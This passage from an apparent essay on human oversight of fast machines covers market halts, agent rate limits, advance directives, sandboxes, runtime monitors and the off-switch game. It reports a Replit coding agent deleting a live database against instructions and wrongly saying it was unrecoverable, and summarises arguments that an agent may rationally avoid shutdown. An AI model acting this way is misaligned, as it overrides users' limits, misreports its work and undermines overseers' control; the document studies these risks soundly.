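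In 2025 the protective-distance formula became a binding part of ISO 10218, along with most of the rest of ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann and colleagues note that the standard also dropped the term "collaborative robot", because safety depends on the whole application. An arm slow and light enough to bump into someone harmlessly becomes dangerous if it holds a knife.

### Five seconds in the flash crash

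Stock exchanges can stop the market, although they can't keep traders at a distance from their machines. On 6 May 2010, a computer program began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. According to the joint report of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, the program adjusted its selling to the volume of trading and ignored the price. High-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

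The Chicago exchange's automatic safeguard against such a fall stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Some sellers held back and more buyers came in. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then recovered. Five seconds is about twice a driver's average take-over time, but hardly anyone could have found out in that time why prices were falling. The pause probably helped mainly by interrupting the programs' reactions to each other, though nobody can know what the price would have done without it.

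Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes, because the pause covered only the futures contract. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of shortly before. US regulators then introduced longer pauses. If a large company's share price moves too far within five minutes and doesn't come back within 15 seconds, trading in the share now usually stops for five minutes. If the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent in a day, the whole stock market usually stops for 15 minutes. In that time a trader can telephone a colleague, look for news and switch off a faulty program.

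A delay of microseconds can make trading fairer by changing which machine wins a race, but it doesn't help people supervise the machines. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, mostly by sending them through a coil of optical fibre about 61 kilometres long. This "speed bump" gives the exchange's own computer time to update certain prices before a fast trader can profit from the old ones. The delay is roughly a thousandth of a blink, so no person can act in that time. It is still long compared with races between fast traders, which typically lasted 5 to 10 microseconds in the London Stock Exchange data that Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill studied.

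### Do halts calm people down?

Trading halts don't necessarily calm a market. Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994) compared halts in individual shares on the New York Stock Exchange with periods in which prices had moved about as much but trading had continued. On the first full day after a halt, trading volume was 230 per cent higher than after the comparison periods, and prices were 50 to 115 per cent more volatile. Exchanges may halt the shares about which people are most uncertain, which would explain part of the difference, but some difference remained after the study allowed for news coverage. The data also come from a time when people made most trading decisions, so the study is weak evidence about halts that interrupt computers.

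Traders may also rush to sell before a halt, for fear of being unable to sell during it. Economists call this the *magnet effect*, because the price seems to be drawn towards the level that triggers the halt. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5 per cent and ended it for the day if the fall reached 7 per cent. On 4 January the market reached both levels, the second within minutes of reopening. On 7 January it did so again, and the trading day lasted less than half an hour, including the pause. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

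The fall had other causes, including worries about the Chinese currency, so the episode doesn't prove that the rule made things worse. The two levels were also unusually close together. In March 2020 the US market hit its 7 per cent limit on four days but never reached the next one at 13 per cent. A working group of exchanges and financial firms later found no significant magnet effect on those days, though the exchanges were judging their own mechanism. A wide gap between the levels probably helps, since traders who have just returned from one halt don't immediately expect another.

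### Slowing an AI agent down

An operator can slow an AI agent with a *rate limit*, which caps how many actions it may take in a given time. Suppose a faulty agent pays refunds to the wrong customers, and staff need five minutes to notice and stop it. At 20 refunds per second it makes 6,000 wrong payments, but with a limit of ten per minute it makes 50. Rate limits help when harm builds up gradually, as at Knight Capital, but not when a single command can do all the damage, such as by deleting a database.

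A confirmation step gives a person time to stop a single command, provided the agent recognises which commands matter. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that Operator, an early agent that used a web browser, was tested on 607 risky tasks and asked for confirmation in 92 per cent of the cases where it should have. In the other 8 per cent, the user had no pause in which to object. On sensitive websites such as email, Operator also stopped working if the user became inactive or went to another page. This keeps the agent from running ahead while the user is away, but someone can keep a page open without reading it, just as Volvo's drivers could keep their eyes on the road without understanding that they had to steer.

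Delaying an action's effect is often less disruptive than delaying the agent itself. Gmail can hold a sent email for up to 30 seconds so the sender can cancel it. An agent's emails and deletions can be held in the same way while it keeps working, and a person who notices a mistake can cancel them. If an agent takes 500 steps a day and five of them are irreversible, holding each of the five for ten minutes adds up to 50 minutes of delay and leaves the other 495 steps at full speed.

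A delay helps only if people use it to think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 people who had to choose which ingredient of a meal to replace to make it healthier. A simulated AI gave them advice, some of it wrong. The study tried several kinds of *cognitive forcing*, features that make people think before they accept an answer. Some participants waited 30 seconds for the advice, some chose for themselves before seeing it, and some saw it only if they asked. People followed wrong advice significantly less often with these designs than when they saw the advice and an explanation straight away, but they still followed it too often. Participants rated the most helpful designs lowest. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others, so the supervisors who most need cognitive forcing, those less inclined to think hard about advice,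 may benefit least from it.

More independence from the machine isn't always an improvement. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-ray images with help from an AI. Those who first recorded their own findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. An employer who measures only how often reviewers overrule the machine would count the lower agreement as a success, even when the AI was right.

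Delays have much larger effects when people are also shown what to look at. Volkamer and colleagues (2017) tested TORPEDO, an email add-on that briefly blocks a link while displaying its real address with the important part highlighted. With it, people judged 85 per cent of fraudulent emails correctly, compared with 43 per cent when the address appeared only in the usual place at the bottom of the window. The study didn't test the delay and the highlighting separately, and the highlighting may well account for most of the improvement. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to hold a command for a few seconds while showing which files the command will delete.

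Even a short wait adds up when it applies to every request. If a developer gets 100 requests a day and each one locks the screen for 30 seconds, she loses 50 minutes, and if 93 of the requests are harmless, more than 46 of those minutes are wasted. She is then likely to switch the confirmations off, as many experienced users of coding agents already do. She loses far less time if the delay applies only to the few steps that nobody can undo. The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose against careless approval would also be much less of a burden if limited to those steps.

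### When the slower side loses

A company that slows its machines may lose business to one that doesn't, and an army that does so may lose lives or a battle. How serious this risk is depends on whether rivals follow a common rule and whether being slightly faster decides the outcome.

Factory robots are an easy case. A slower robot produces less, but competitors who have to meet the same safety requirements lose output too. In the EU, following ISO 10218 helps manufacturers show that their robots comply with machinery law. A rival abroad may still ignore the standard, but the speed of its robots near people usually has little effect on what its products cost.

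At the time of the flash crash, US exchanges had no common rule for slowing trading in a single share. The New York Stock Exchange switched a share to slower trading when its price moved sharply, but other exchanges didn't have to follow, so orders could go to them instead. Participants argued afterwards over whether this had made the crash worse. Regulators later introduced pauses that apply to a share on all US exchanges at once, so no exchange loses customers to the others by stopping.

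Attackers don't follow common rules. The security company CrowdStrike reported that in 2024 criminals took 48 minutes on average to move from the first computer they broke into to another one on the same network, and the fastest took 51 seconds. A defender who needs ten minutes to approve each response would often be in time on average but hopelessly late against the fastest intruder. (CrowdStrike sells defensive software and has a commercial interest in such numbers.)

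Even so, the defender can still require human approval for some actions. Software can disconnect a suspicious laptop within a second, and if the software was wrong, the laptop's owner loses an hour of work. Wiping a server is much harder to undo and rarely stops an attacker any sooner than disconnecting it would, so it can wait for a person's approval. The objection is strongest when an action has to be fast and is also irreversible, as with the missile that reaches a ship in 50 seconds.

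A pause usually does little harm when an AI agent works in an office, because most such agents have no opponent waiting to exploit the delay. The pressure to work faster comes from buyers, who may prefer the agent that finishes first and asks fewer questions. A developer gains little by being the only one to add pauses that annoy users, which is a good reason for a rule that covers all developers. The rule needs to be narrow, because requiring a delay at every step would give companies a strong incentive to evade it.

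### Shorter texts, louder alarms and more practice

An employer who can't slow the machine may try to help the supervisor keep up by giving her summaries. At an average reading speed, she needs 42 minutes to read a 10,000-word record of what an agent did, but less than a minute to read a 200-word summary. With summaries she can check far more agents, but only for problems that the summaries mention. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared nearly 5,000 language-model summaries of scientific texts with the original texts or with summaries written by people. The odds of an over-broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by people. Newer models may do better, but an agent's record contains the kind of detail that summaries tend to lose, such as a test that passed only after the agent had changed it. A summary works better as a guide to which parts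 of the record to read than as a replacement for the record.

Alerts help people notice problems sooner, especially if people can hear or feel them, as the take-over experiments suggest. But there can be too many, as in hospitals. Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded alarms in five intensive care units for a month and counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Of the heart-rhythm alarms they examined, 89 per cent were false. Nurses who responded to every alarm would have no time for anything else, so they learn to ignore some. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms, but no threshold eliminates them without delaying or silencing some true ones.

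Training makes people faster at problems they have practised, as drivers were at their second take-over. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) found that airline pilots in a simulator responded well to emergencies presented in the form familiar from their training, but more slowly and much less consistently when the same emergencies came as a surprise. Airlines can make their exercises less predictable, but it is harder to prepare people for a new kind of fault in an AI agent, and companies often want a person supervising because of such faults.

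### Would a direct link to the brain help?

A *brain-computer interface* records brain activity and turns it into commands. Neuralink and others have presented such interfaces as a way for people to keep pace with AI, on the assumption that the bottleneck is how fast people can speak or use their hands.

A machine could respond sooner to a quick physical reaction by detecting the person's intention before they move. Haufe and colleagues (2011) recorded brain signals through the scalp and signals from the leg muscles while people drove in a simulator and had to brake suddenly. Together, the signals revealed the intention to brake about 130 milliseconds before the driver pressed the pedal. At 100 km/h, a car travels 3.6 metres in that time. The system would have to avoid braking when a driver only thinks about it, because, as Jiang points out, the brain may prepare an action and then cancel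 it.

The gain is much smaller for supervisors who read and judge. Jiang distinguishes between what an interface records, what a computer can decode from the recording, and what the person has decided to express. Adding electrodes increases the amount recorded and often improves the decoding. But the person still has to form a goal, choose among the options and confirm the choice, and people seem to do this at around the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for other tasks. Beyond a certain point, more electrodes therefore make the person's decisions easier to decode but no faster.

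Jiang also doubts that the brain makes decisions much faster than the body can act on them. Mammal brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, yet many of their rhythms have similar frequencies. One proposed explanation is that brains have to keep time with muscles, which work at similar speeds in all these animals. This evidence is suggestive at best, and Jiang leaves open whether people have faster internal plans that no experiment has yet measured. He argues from existing research and reports no new experiment.

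Existing brain implants would do little to speed up most supervisors. In a 2023 study by Willett and colleagues, a woman who could no longer speak clearly used implanted electrodes to produce 62 words per minute, with about one word in four wrong when she used a 125,000-word vocabulary. This was a great improvement for her, but people type at 51 words per minute on average, and most speak at about 150.

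Confirmation matters even more in supervision than in conversation. If an interface sends an approval as soon as it detects that a reviewer is inclined to approve an agent's request, it saves a fraction of a second by removing her chance to change her mind.

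## Can people set the limits before the machine starts?

A supervisor who can't keep up with a machine can still make some decisions before it starts. An investor who will be on a plane all day can tell her broker's computer to sell a share if its price falls below £20. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI*, a proposal for governing AI agents, that a trade within such settings is fairly attributed to the person who chose them, even if a computer makes it in milliseconds.

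The investor doesn't have to respond within the intervention window, because she decided the evening before, when she could take as long as she liked. But she has to foresee the situation. If the price drops to £19 for a tenth of a second, the computer sells her shares, even though she probably wouldn't have wanted it to.

### Directives signed in advance

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, applies the same idea to war. She proposes that a commander sign an *advance control directive* before an autonomous system goes somewhere people can't intervene. Some operations, such as automatic defence against a cyberattack, are too fast for people to follow. Others are so slow and uneventful that nobody can keep paying attention to them, as when an uncrewed vessel crosses an ocean at a few knots.

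The commander prepares by working with the system in exercises and simulations. The simulator slows fast operations so that the commander can think through each decision, and speeds up slow ones so that weeks at sea pass at a pace a person can follow. Lawyers, engineers, simulation experts, decision scientists and experienced officers help work out what the system may do in each scenario. The commander who prepares the directive then signs it. Devitt suggests that, as a general rule, the next commander up must understand the directive's main points and accept ultimate responsibility for using the system.

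The directive describes the system, including its range, sensors and weaknesses, and the terrain and weather it needs. It lists the authorised missions, the legal obligations, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It states what the manufacturer and the commander are each responsible for. It also covers safety procedures, the recovery of damaged equipment and the records that investigators will need afterwards. Devitt describes using robots to search for trapped miners and torpedoes to disable a ship as fairly uncontroversial. She argues that a justified weapon ought to have such a directive, but doesn't argue for any particular weapon.

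A directive applies for "a specified temporal period" while the system is out of contact. Devitt doesn't say how long the period should be, or which events should end it early.

Her account of responsibility explains why the preparation is so thorough. She holds that people are responsible for a decision if they make it freely, know enough about the circumstances, can reasonably foresee the consequences and are capable of acting. Someone who has two seconds to approve a strike may meet none of these conditions, whereas a commander who has spent weeks in a simulator might meet all of them. She doesn't see the delay between decision and effect as a problem, because people often feel responsible over long periods, as a gardener who plants in spring does for the harvest six months later. She also wants a named commander, not a whole team, to answer for the directive, because other countries need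 to know who is responsible for an act of war.

Devitt based the idea on the advance care directives that patients have signed since the 1970s, often to refuse tube feeding or resuscitation if they can no longer speak for themselves. These directives carry more legal weight if the patient was well informed and discussed the choices with doctors several times. She accepts that although they have helped some patients, such as people with dementia, a good deal of evidence suggests that they do little for the outcomes that matter most. Illnesses take unexpected turns, and no conversation can cover every combination of disease, treatment and prognosis.

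She replies that engineers can restrict a machine to a few functions that people can plan for, and that a machine, unlike a patient, won't change its mind about the agreement. Her point about restriction is good, but a machine that never departs from the agreement will also follow an outdated plan more strictly than a person would. A hospital patient usually has a doctor or relative at the bedside who can interpret the directive, while a vessel out of contact has nobody to do this. Patients also decide about their own bodies, whereas a commander's directive may decide what happens to people who never agreed to it.

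### A ceasefire on the ninth day

Suppose a directive authorises an armed vessel to disable enemy warships in a strait for 21 days without contact. On the ninth day the two sides agree to a ceasefire, and an enemy warship enters the strait to rescue passengers from a sinking ferry. The vessel correctly identifies the warship, confirms that it is in the permitted area and period, and attacks, following every clause of the directive.

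Devitt considers the related problem of whether an autonomous vessel that passes a stranded boat should help, even though this would reveal its position, and whether the commander is to blame if it doesn't. The directive can settle this if somebody asks the question beforehand, but nobody asked about the ceasefire.

By her own conditions, commanders aren't responsible for consequences they couldn't have foreseen. The directive would then fail to make them responsible in the very cases that nobody planned for. Blycha and colleagues suggest a solution in their discussion of civil liability, where the law requires a person to foresee the kind of harm but not exactly how it happens. No commander could have predicted this ferry, but every commander knows that wars have ceasefires and that warships sometimes rescue people. The commander can therefore be held responsible for sending out a weapon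 that couldn't receive information about either for three weeks.

On this view, the longer the period, the less likely the directive is to still reflect the commander's judgement. If there is a 2 per cent chance each day of an event that would make the commander withdraw it, that probability is 94 per cent after 3 days (0.98<sup>3</sup>) and 65 per cent after 21 days. People with open-ended orders have the same problem. The Japanese officer Hiroo Onoda went on fighting in the Philippines until 1974, when his former commander travelled there to cancel Onoda's 1944 orders.

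### Limits on place and duration

Limits on area and time give some protection even against events that nobody thought of, because less can happen in a small area within a short time. Suppose one civilian boat per hour enters each 100 square kilometres of a stretch of sea. A weapon that searches 10 square kilometres for half an hour will meet, on average, one boat in every 20 missions. If it searches 1,000 square kilometres for 12 hours, it will meet about 120 in a single mission. The commander can see that the second mission is far more dangerous to the boats without knowing what they are doing there.

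States have used time limits of this kind for more than a century. The Hague Convention of 1907 on sea mines forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. It also forbids torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target.

A 1996 protocol on landmines sets a maximum failure rate for such a limit. When an army scatters anti-personnel mines from aircraft or artillery, no more than 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Counting the backup that deactivates them, no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. An advance control directive could set a similar maximum for vessels that fail to disarm themselves when their time is up.

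### Limits on orders and credit

Some American stockbrokers used to let customers' computers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange in the broker's name. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires automatic checks before an order reaches the exchange. The broker's system must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, fall outside set bounds for price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must keep control of these checks, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

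Brokers need more than one kind of check. Suppose a broker limits each order to 10,000 shares and each customer to $5 million in total. If a trader types 1,000,000 instead of 10,000, the size check blocks the order. But if a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 500 shares at $20, every order passes the size check. Each order is worth $10,000, so the program reaches the credit limit after 500 orders, or half a second, and the credit check stops it even though no one has worked out what is wrong.

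A limit has to be able to block an order, because a hurried person can dismiss a warning. Knight Capital had set a limit of $2 million for the account that collected its faulty trades, but hadn't connected that limit to any automatic control. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order worth $444 billion. According to British regulators, Citigroup's systems blocked $255 billion of it and let the rest through to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had seen a window with hundreds of warnings, but could dismiss it without scrolling through them.

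### Permissions, budgets and isolated environments

An AI agent's *permissions* determine which data and tools it can use. They are more reliable than instructions, because an instruction works only if the model follows it. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told it not to change anything without his approval, but it deleted the application's live database. Replit then began separating test databases from live ones so that an agent's experiments wouldn't affect real records.

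A *budget* limits the money and computing time an agent can use, or the number of actions it can take. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. An improved version did better at Anthropic, but at the Wall Street Journal's offices it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A rule against selling below cost would have prevented the losses on the cubes but not the purchase of the fish. A $500 cap on total losses would have cut the damage by at least half without anyone having to predict the specific mistakes.

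A rule against a particular action helps only if somebody foresaw that action, while a cap on area, time or money also limits the harm from actions nobody foresaw. But if people set the cap too low, the machine can't do its job.

An *isolated environment*, or sandbox, cuts the agent off from the rest of the computer and the network, except for connections its operator allows. Blycha and colleagues describe one such system, NVIDIA's OpenShell, which blocks any policy change that would give an agent new access through its credentials until a person reviews it. The person then reviews changes to the limits instead of every action, which takes far less time.

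Isolation can fail, as it did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Most useful agents also need some outside access, and an agent that can send email can ask somebody else to do what its own permissions forbid. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the EU's AI Act assumes people can define a system's boundaries when they put it into use and that its risks then stay fairly stable. That assumption fits a program that scores loan applications better than an agent that adapts as it works and uses outside tools. Operators can partly address the problem by making limits expire, so that someone has to review them.

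### When nobody answers

A machine that reaches a limit and asks for help also needs a rule for what to do when no one replies. The right rule depends on what happens if the machine does nothing. An agent that asks to delete a database should leave it in place if it gets no answer. A hospital ventilator that loses contact with its control panel should keep the patient breathing at the last setting and sound an alarm, because stopping could kill the patient.

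Even a sensible fallback can be wrong in a particular situation. In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her too and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and started the usual fallback of pulling over, which dragged her about 6 metres under the car. Pulling over is normally safer than standing in traffic, but its safety depends on the car correctly detecting whether anyone is underneath.

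Some fallbacks also have a deadline. Suppose a drone is 10 kilometres from its base, flies at 10 metres per second and has 25 minutes of battery left. It needs almost 17 minutes to fly home, so it can wait a little over 8 minutes for an answer. If it waits longer, it can no longer get home, which is the fallback its designers chose.

### Staging and undo

People can lengthen the intervention window by making actions smaller or reversible. With *staging*, an action first takes effect in a small part of the system. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't start and receive the corrected version, so people had to repair them by hand. If the company had first sent the update to 1 per cent of those computers and watched them for an hour,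 about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases for such updates.

Being able to undo an action gives the supervisor more time to catch a mistake. If deleted files stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, their owner has 30 days to notice the error. A nightly backup helps less, because if an agent deletes a database at 5 p.m. and the last backup is from midnight, the company loses 17 hours of work. The supervisor also has to know what she can undo. Replit's agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore his database, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

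Nobody can undo a death, or make a patient's leaked medical records secret again. A bank can sometimes recall a mistaken transfer, but a cryptocurrency payment normally comes back only if the recipient agrees. A reversible action can also become irreversible over time. If an agent enters wrong addresses in a customer database for three weeks while staff are working in the same records, restoring the old version would also remove the staff's work.

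Staging and undo suit slow but thorough supervisors because the machine can act at full speed and the person has time to check afterwards. If an action can't be reversed, people have to rely on limits set beforehand.

### Legal limits that travel with the agent

Companies mostly set these limits for their own systems, and another company that deals with an agent can't see what its owner has authorised. Blycha and colleagues propose a common system called Autonomy Under Law Architecture. An independent register would link each AI agent to a person or company that answers for it. That person or company would sign contracts and policies in ordinary language, with matching clauses that a computer can check.

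Before the agent acts, a program called the *legal interlock* compares the proposed action with these clauses. It can allow the action, deny it, refer it to a central system that has information the interlock lacks, or send it to the responsible person. Suppose a hospital lets its agent spend up to £5,000 on supplies from listed companies and requires a manager's approval for orders above that, up to £20,000. The interlock allows a £3,000 order from a listed company, sends an £8,000 order to the manager and denies one for £50,000. If the agent creates other agents to help, it can give them only authority that it has itself.

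The agent also carries a credential that suppliers can check, which matters when the hospital withdraws the agent's authority. At common law, an organisation that has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound by a deal the agent makes afterwards, if the other side acted in good faith and didn't know of the withdrawal. In the proposed system, the withdrawal cancels the credentials of the agent and all the agents beneath it. A supplier that hasn't learned of the cancellation stops relying on the credential when it expires. If credentials last ten minutes, a supplier can rely on a cancelled one for ten minutes at most. Shorter periods reduce this risk, but an agent that briefly loses its connection then has to stop work sooner.

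Blycha and colleagues describe a fictional mountain search-and-rescue drone with a chip that checks every manoeuvre against the mission plan, even when the drone is out of radio contact. The drone's authority ends at limits set in the plan. This design includes the expiry of authority that Devitt leaves open, but somebody still has to choose the limits.

The system can require two people to separately approve the most serious actions. Blycha and colleagues compare this to a bronze tiger from the Chinese state of Qin, more than 2,000 years old. A commander who wanted to mobilise fifty or more armoured soldiers had to match his half of the tiger with the ruler's half, unless beacon fires signalled an emergency. The ruler evidently allowed this exception because his approval might come too late, but it meant that a false alarm could let a commander mobilise soldiers without it.

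The proposal is still a design. Blycha and colleagues are running simulations to find out how much harm it would prevent. They also invite governments and companies to discuss using it, so they have an interest in its success. How well it works depends on how many people take part, because an unregistered agent can still deal with anyone who doesn't ask for a credential.

A more basic weakness is that the clauses don't restrict anything their drafters left out. Blycha and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes a shop profitable by misleading customers about prices. The agent can do this while staying below the spending limit and dealing only with approved companies. Blycha and colleagues would have an AI model judge whether a message is misleading, which relies on one machine to supervise another.

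### Choosing the right purpose

Wiener wrote that if people can't interrupt a machine, they had better be sure its purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He imagined a machine that learns to conduct a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a war the country doesn't survive. He also recalled W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

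The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that if people leave something they care about out of a machine's goal, the machine may give it up entirely for a tiny gain in what the goal includes. Suppose a delivery robot must minimise travel time, and the main road takes 30 minutes while a street full of playing children takes 28. The robot takes the street to save two minutes because its goal doesn't include the children's safety. Its owner can forbid that street, but there may be another one like it. A speed limit of 10 km/h near people would reduce the danger in every street, though the robot would still have no reason to avoid the children. Such a limit is also easier to get right than the goal, since the owner can choose a safe speed without listing everything she values.

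### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell instead suggested leaving the machine uncertain about its goal, so that it has a reason to let a person stop it.

Suppose an AI agent could cancel some of a company's software subscriptions. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that this would be worth +10 to the owner and a 40 per cent chance that she still needs some of them, which would make it worth −10. The agent is designed to do whatever is best for her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the cancellation and let her decide. She knows what she needs, so she will allow a good cancellation and stop a bad one.

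| The agent's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) | 2 |
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Let the owner decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Letting her decide is best because her "no" turns a loss of 10 into 0. If *U* is the value of the action to her, the general result is:

$$E[\max(U, 0)] \ \geq\ \max(E[U],\, 0)$$

In this model, letting a person decide is always at least as good for the agent as the better of its other two options, acting and switching itself off. It is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. If the agent were certain that the action was good, it would gain nothing by asking.

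The advantage shrinks if the owner makes mistakes, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, letting her decide is worth 6 − 10*e*. Once she is wrong more than 40 per cent of the time, the agent does better by ignoring her.

Ryan Carey objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that the result depends on programmers describing the possible goals correctly. If what the owner wants isn't among the goals the agent considers, it may conclude that her order to stop contains no useful information, and carry on. Carey therefore recommends looking for designs in which shutdown depends on one small component that engineers can verify, rather than on a correct description of all human goals.

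Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, raised the problem that the agent's uncertainty may not last. An agent that has watched its owner long enough might become 99.9 per cent sure that the cancellation is good. Letting her decide would then be worth only 0.01 more than acting at once, so even a slight loss from waiting would outweigh the benefit. Acting without her does no harm if the agent is right, but the off switch matters most when the agent is confident and wrong.

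Andrew Garber and colleagues changed another assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), in which the agent may know things that the person doesn't. They found that it can then be best for the agent to avoid being switched off, even if the person is perfectly rational. Machines often do know things their supervisors don't, because they have different sensors and read far more. But developers don't build today's language-model agents to calculate expected values as the agent in the game does, so the game is better evidence about a possible design than about how existing agents behave.

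The original game gives the owner as much time as she needs. Suppose instead that she answers in time with probability *p*. Acting without asking her is worth 2. If the agent does nothing when she is silent, asking is worth 6*p*, which is more than 2 only if *p* is above one third. If the agent goes ahead when she is silent, asking is worth 2 + 4*p*. With a one in ten chance of a timely answer, that is 2.4, hardly more than acting without asking.

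The result changes if a bad cancellation has a value of −100 instead of −10. Acting without an answer then has an expected value of −34, so the agent should do nothing until the owner replies. If she is slow, she loses some of the benefit but is safe. Waiting is safe here because doing nothing has a value of zero in the game. For the Patriot crew, doing nothing might have been fatal, so a machine in their position couldn't have made itself safe by waiting for a person.

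## Can machines supervise machines for us?

A person can also be too slow to save a fighter jet diving towards the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him to recover when the jet was at 12,500 feet, and again at 11,000 and 9,000. At about the third call, software on the student's jet took over, levelled the wings and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

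The jet fell more than 900 feet per second on average, so the three calls probably took less than four seconds. The instructor had enough time to notice the danger, understand it and decide what to do. But he could act only through a pilot who couldn't hear him, while the software had direct access to the flight controls.

### A simple monitor for a complicated controller

The software on the jet is an example of *runtime assurance*. Engineers leave a complex controller in charge and add an *automated monitor*, a separate program that checks its actions as they happen and can block them. In the version known as Simplex, the monitor hands control to a simpler backup controller when it predicts that the system is about to become unsafe. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule, which in slightly simplified form is:

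$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if the predicted next state is in } C_S \\ u_{\text{b}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*u*<sub>des</sub> is the command from the complex controller, *u*<sub>b</sub> is the backup's command and *u*<sub>act</sub> is the one that takes effect. *C*<sub>S</sub> is the set of safe states. A state is safe only if the system can still avoid harm from there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which is unsafe even before it hits the wall because it can't stop in time.

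The car from the first example, which drives at 20 metres per second and needs 25 metres to stop, shows how the rule works. Suppose a monitor checks the car ten times a second, so the car moves 2 metres between checks. At 28 metres from the wall, the next check will come at 26 metres, so the driver keeps control. At 26 metres, the next check would come at 24, which is too late, so the monitor brakes at once and the car stops a metre short of the wall. A person who needs 1.5 seconds to respond would have to see the wall from 55 metres away. If the monitor also took over at 55 metres, it would interrupt every driver who was going to brake at 40.

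The monitor needs information about how the car brakes but not about how the driver makes decisions. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the same monitor therefore works whether the driver is a person, an ordinary program or a neural network. Verifying the monitor doesn't get harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and engineers don't have to verify it again each time they update that controller.

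However, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the monitor's model of the car. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, so it would need 100 metres to stop. A monitor still set for a stopping distance of 25 metres would take over far too late.

### The F-16 that pulls itself up

The system on the student's jet is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It repeatedly calculates the path the jet would follow if it levelled its wings and pulled up at that moment, and compares this path with a stored map of terrain heights. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over. According to Defence Blog, it needs no action from the pilot, but the pilot can override it.

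Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. If the system took the controls whenever the ground was near, they couldn't do their work and would want to switch it off. Its designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. The system waits until almost the last moment to take over, when an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already. This keeps unnecessary takeovers rare but leaves little margin if the map is wrong.

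The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, and the two counts probably date from different times. The laboratory also estimates that three-quarters of F-16 fatalities come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98 per cent of those. If both estimates are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 fatalities.

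Both organisations helped to develop the system. A count of saves also leaves out how often it took over needlessly or too late. But the individual cases are convincing, because an unconscious pilot in a dive has almost no other way to survive. Popular Science reported two more such cases over Nevada within about six months. In one, the software took over at about 2,600 feet.

In all these cases, the main controller was a person. The same monitor could supervise a computer pilot, since it works from the aircraft's position and motion. But software that constantly flew close to the limit would test the monitor far more often than people do.

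### Harm that a formula can't measure

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that runtime monitors mainly protect the vehicle itself, for example by keeping it on the road. A detour might pass every collision check but leave the vehicle with too little fuel to reach its destination. The paper proposes also checking whether commands would prevent the vehicle from completing its trip, which is possible because a computer can calculate distance and fuel.

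Such a check is much harder to write for an AI agent. If an agent deletes a folder, this may be what the user wanted or it may be a disaster, and the command looks the same in both cases. The monitor has to work out what the user authorised, usually from a few sentences of ordinary language, so developers often use another AI model as the monitor.

### An AI model that approves commands

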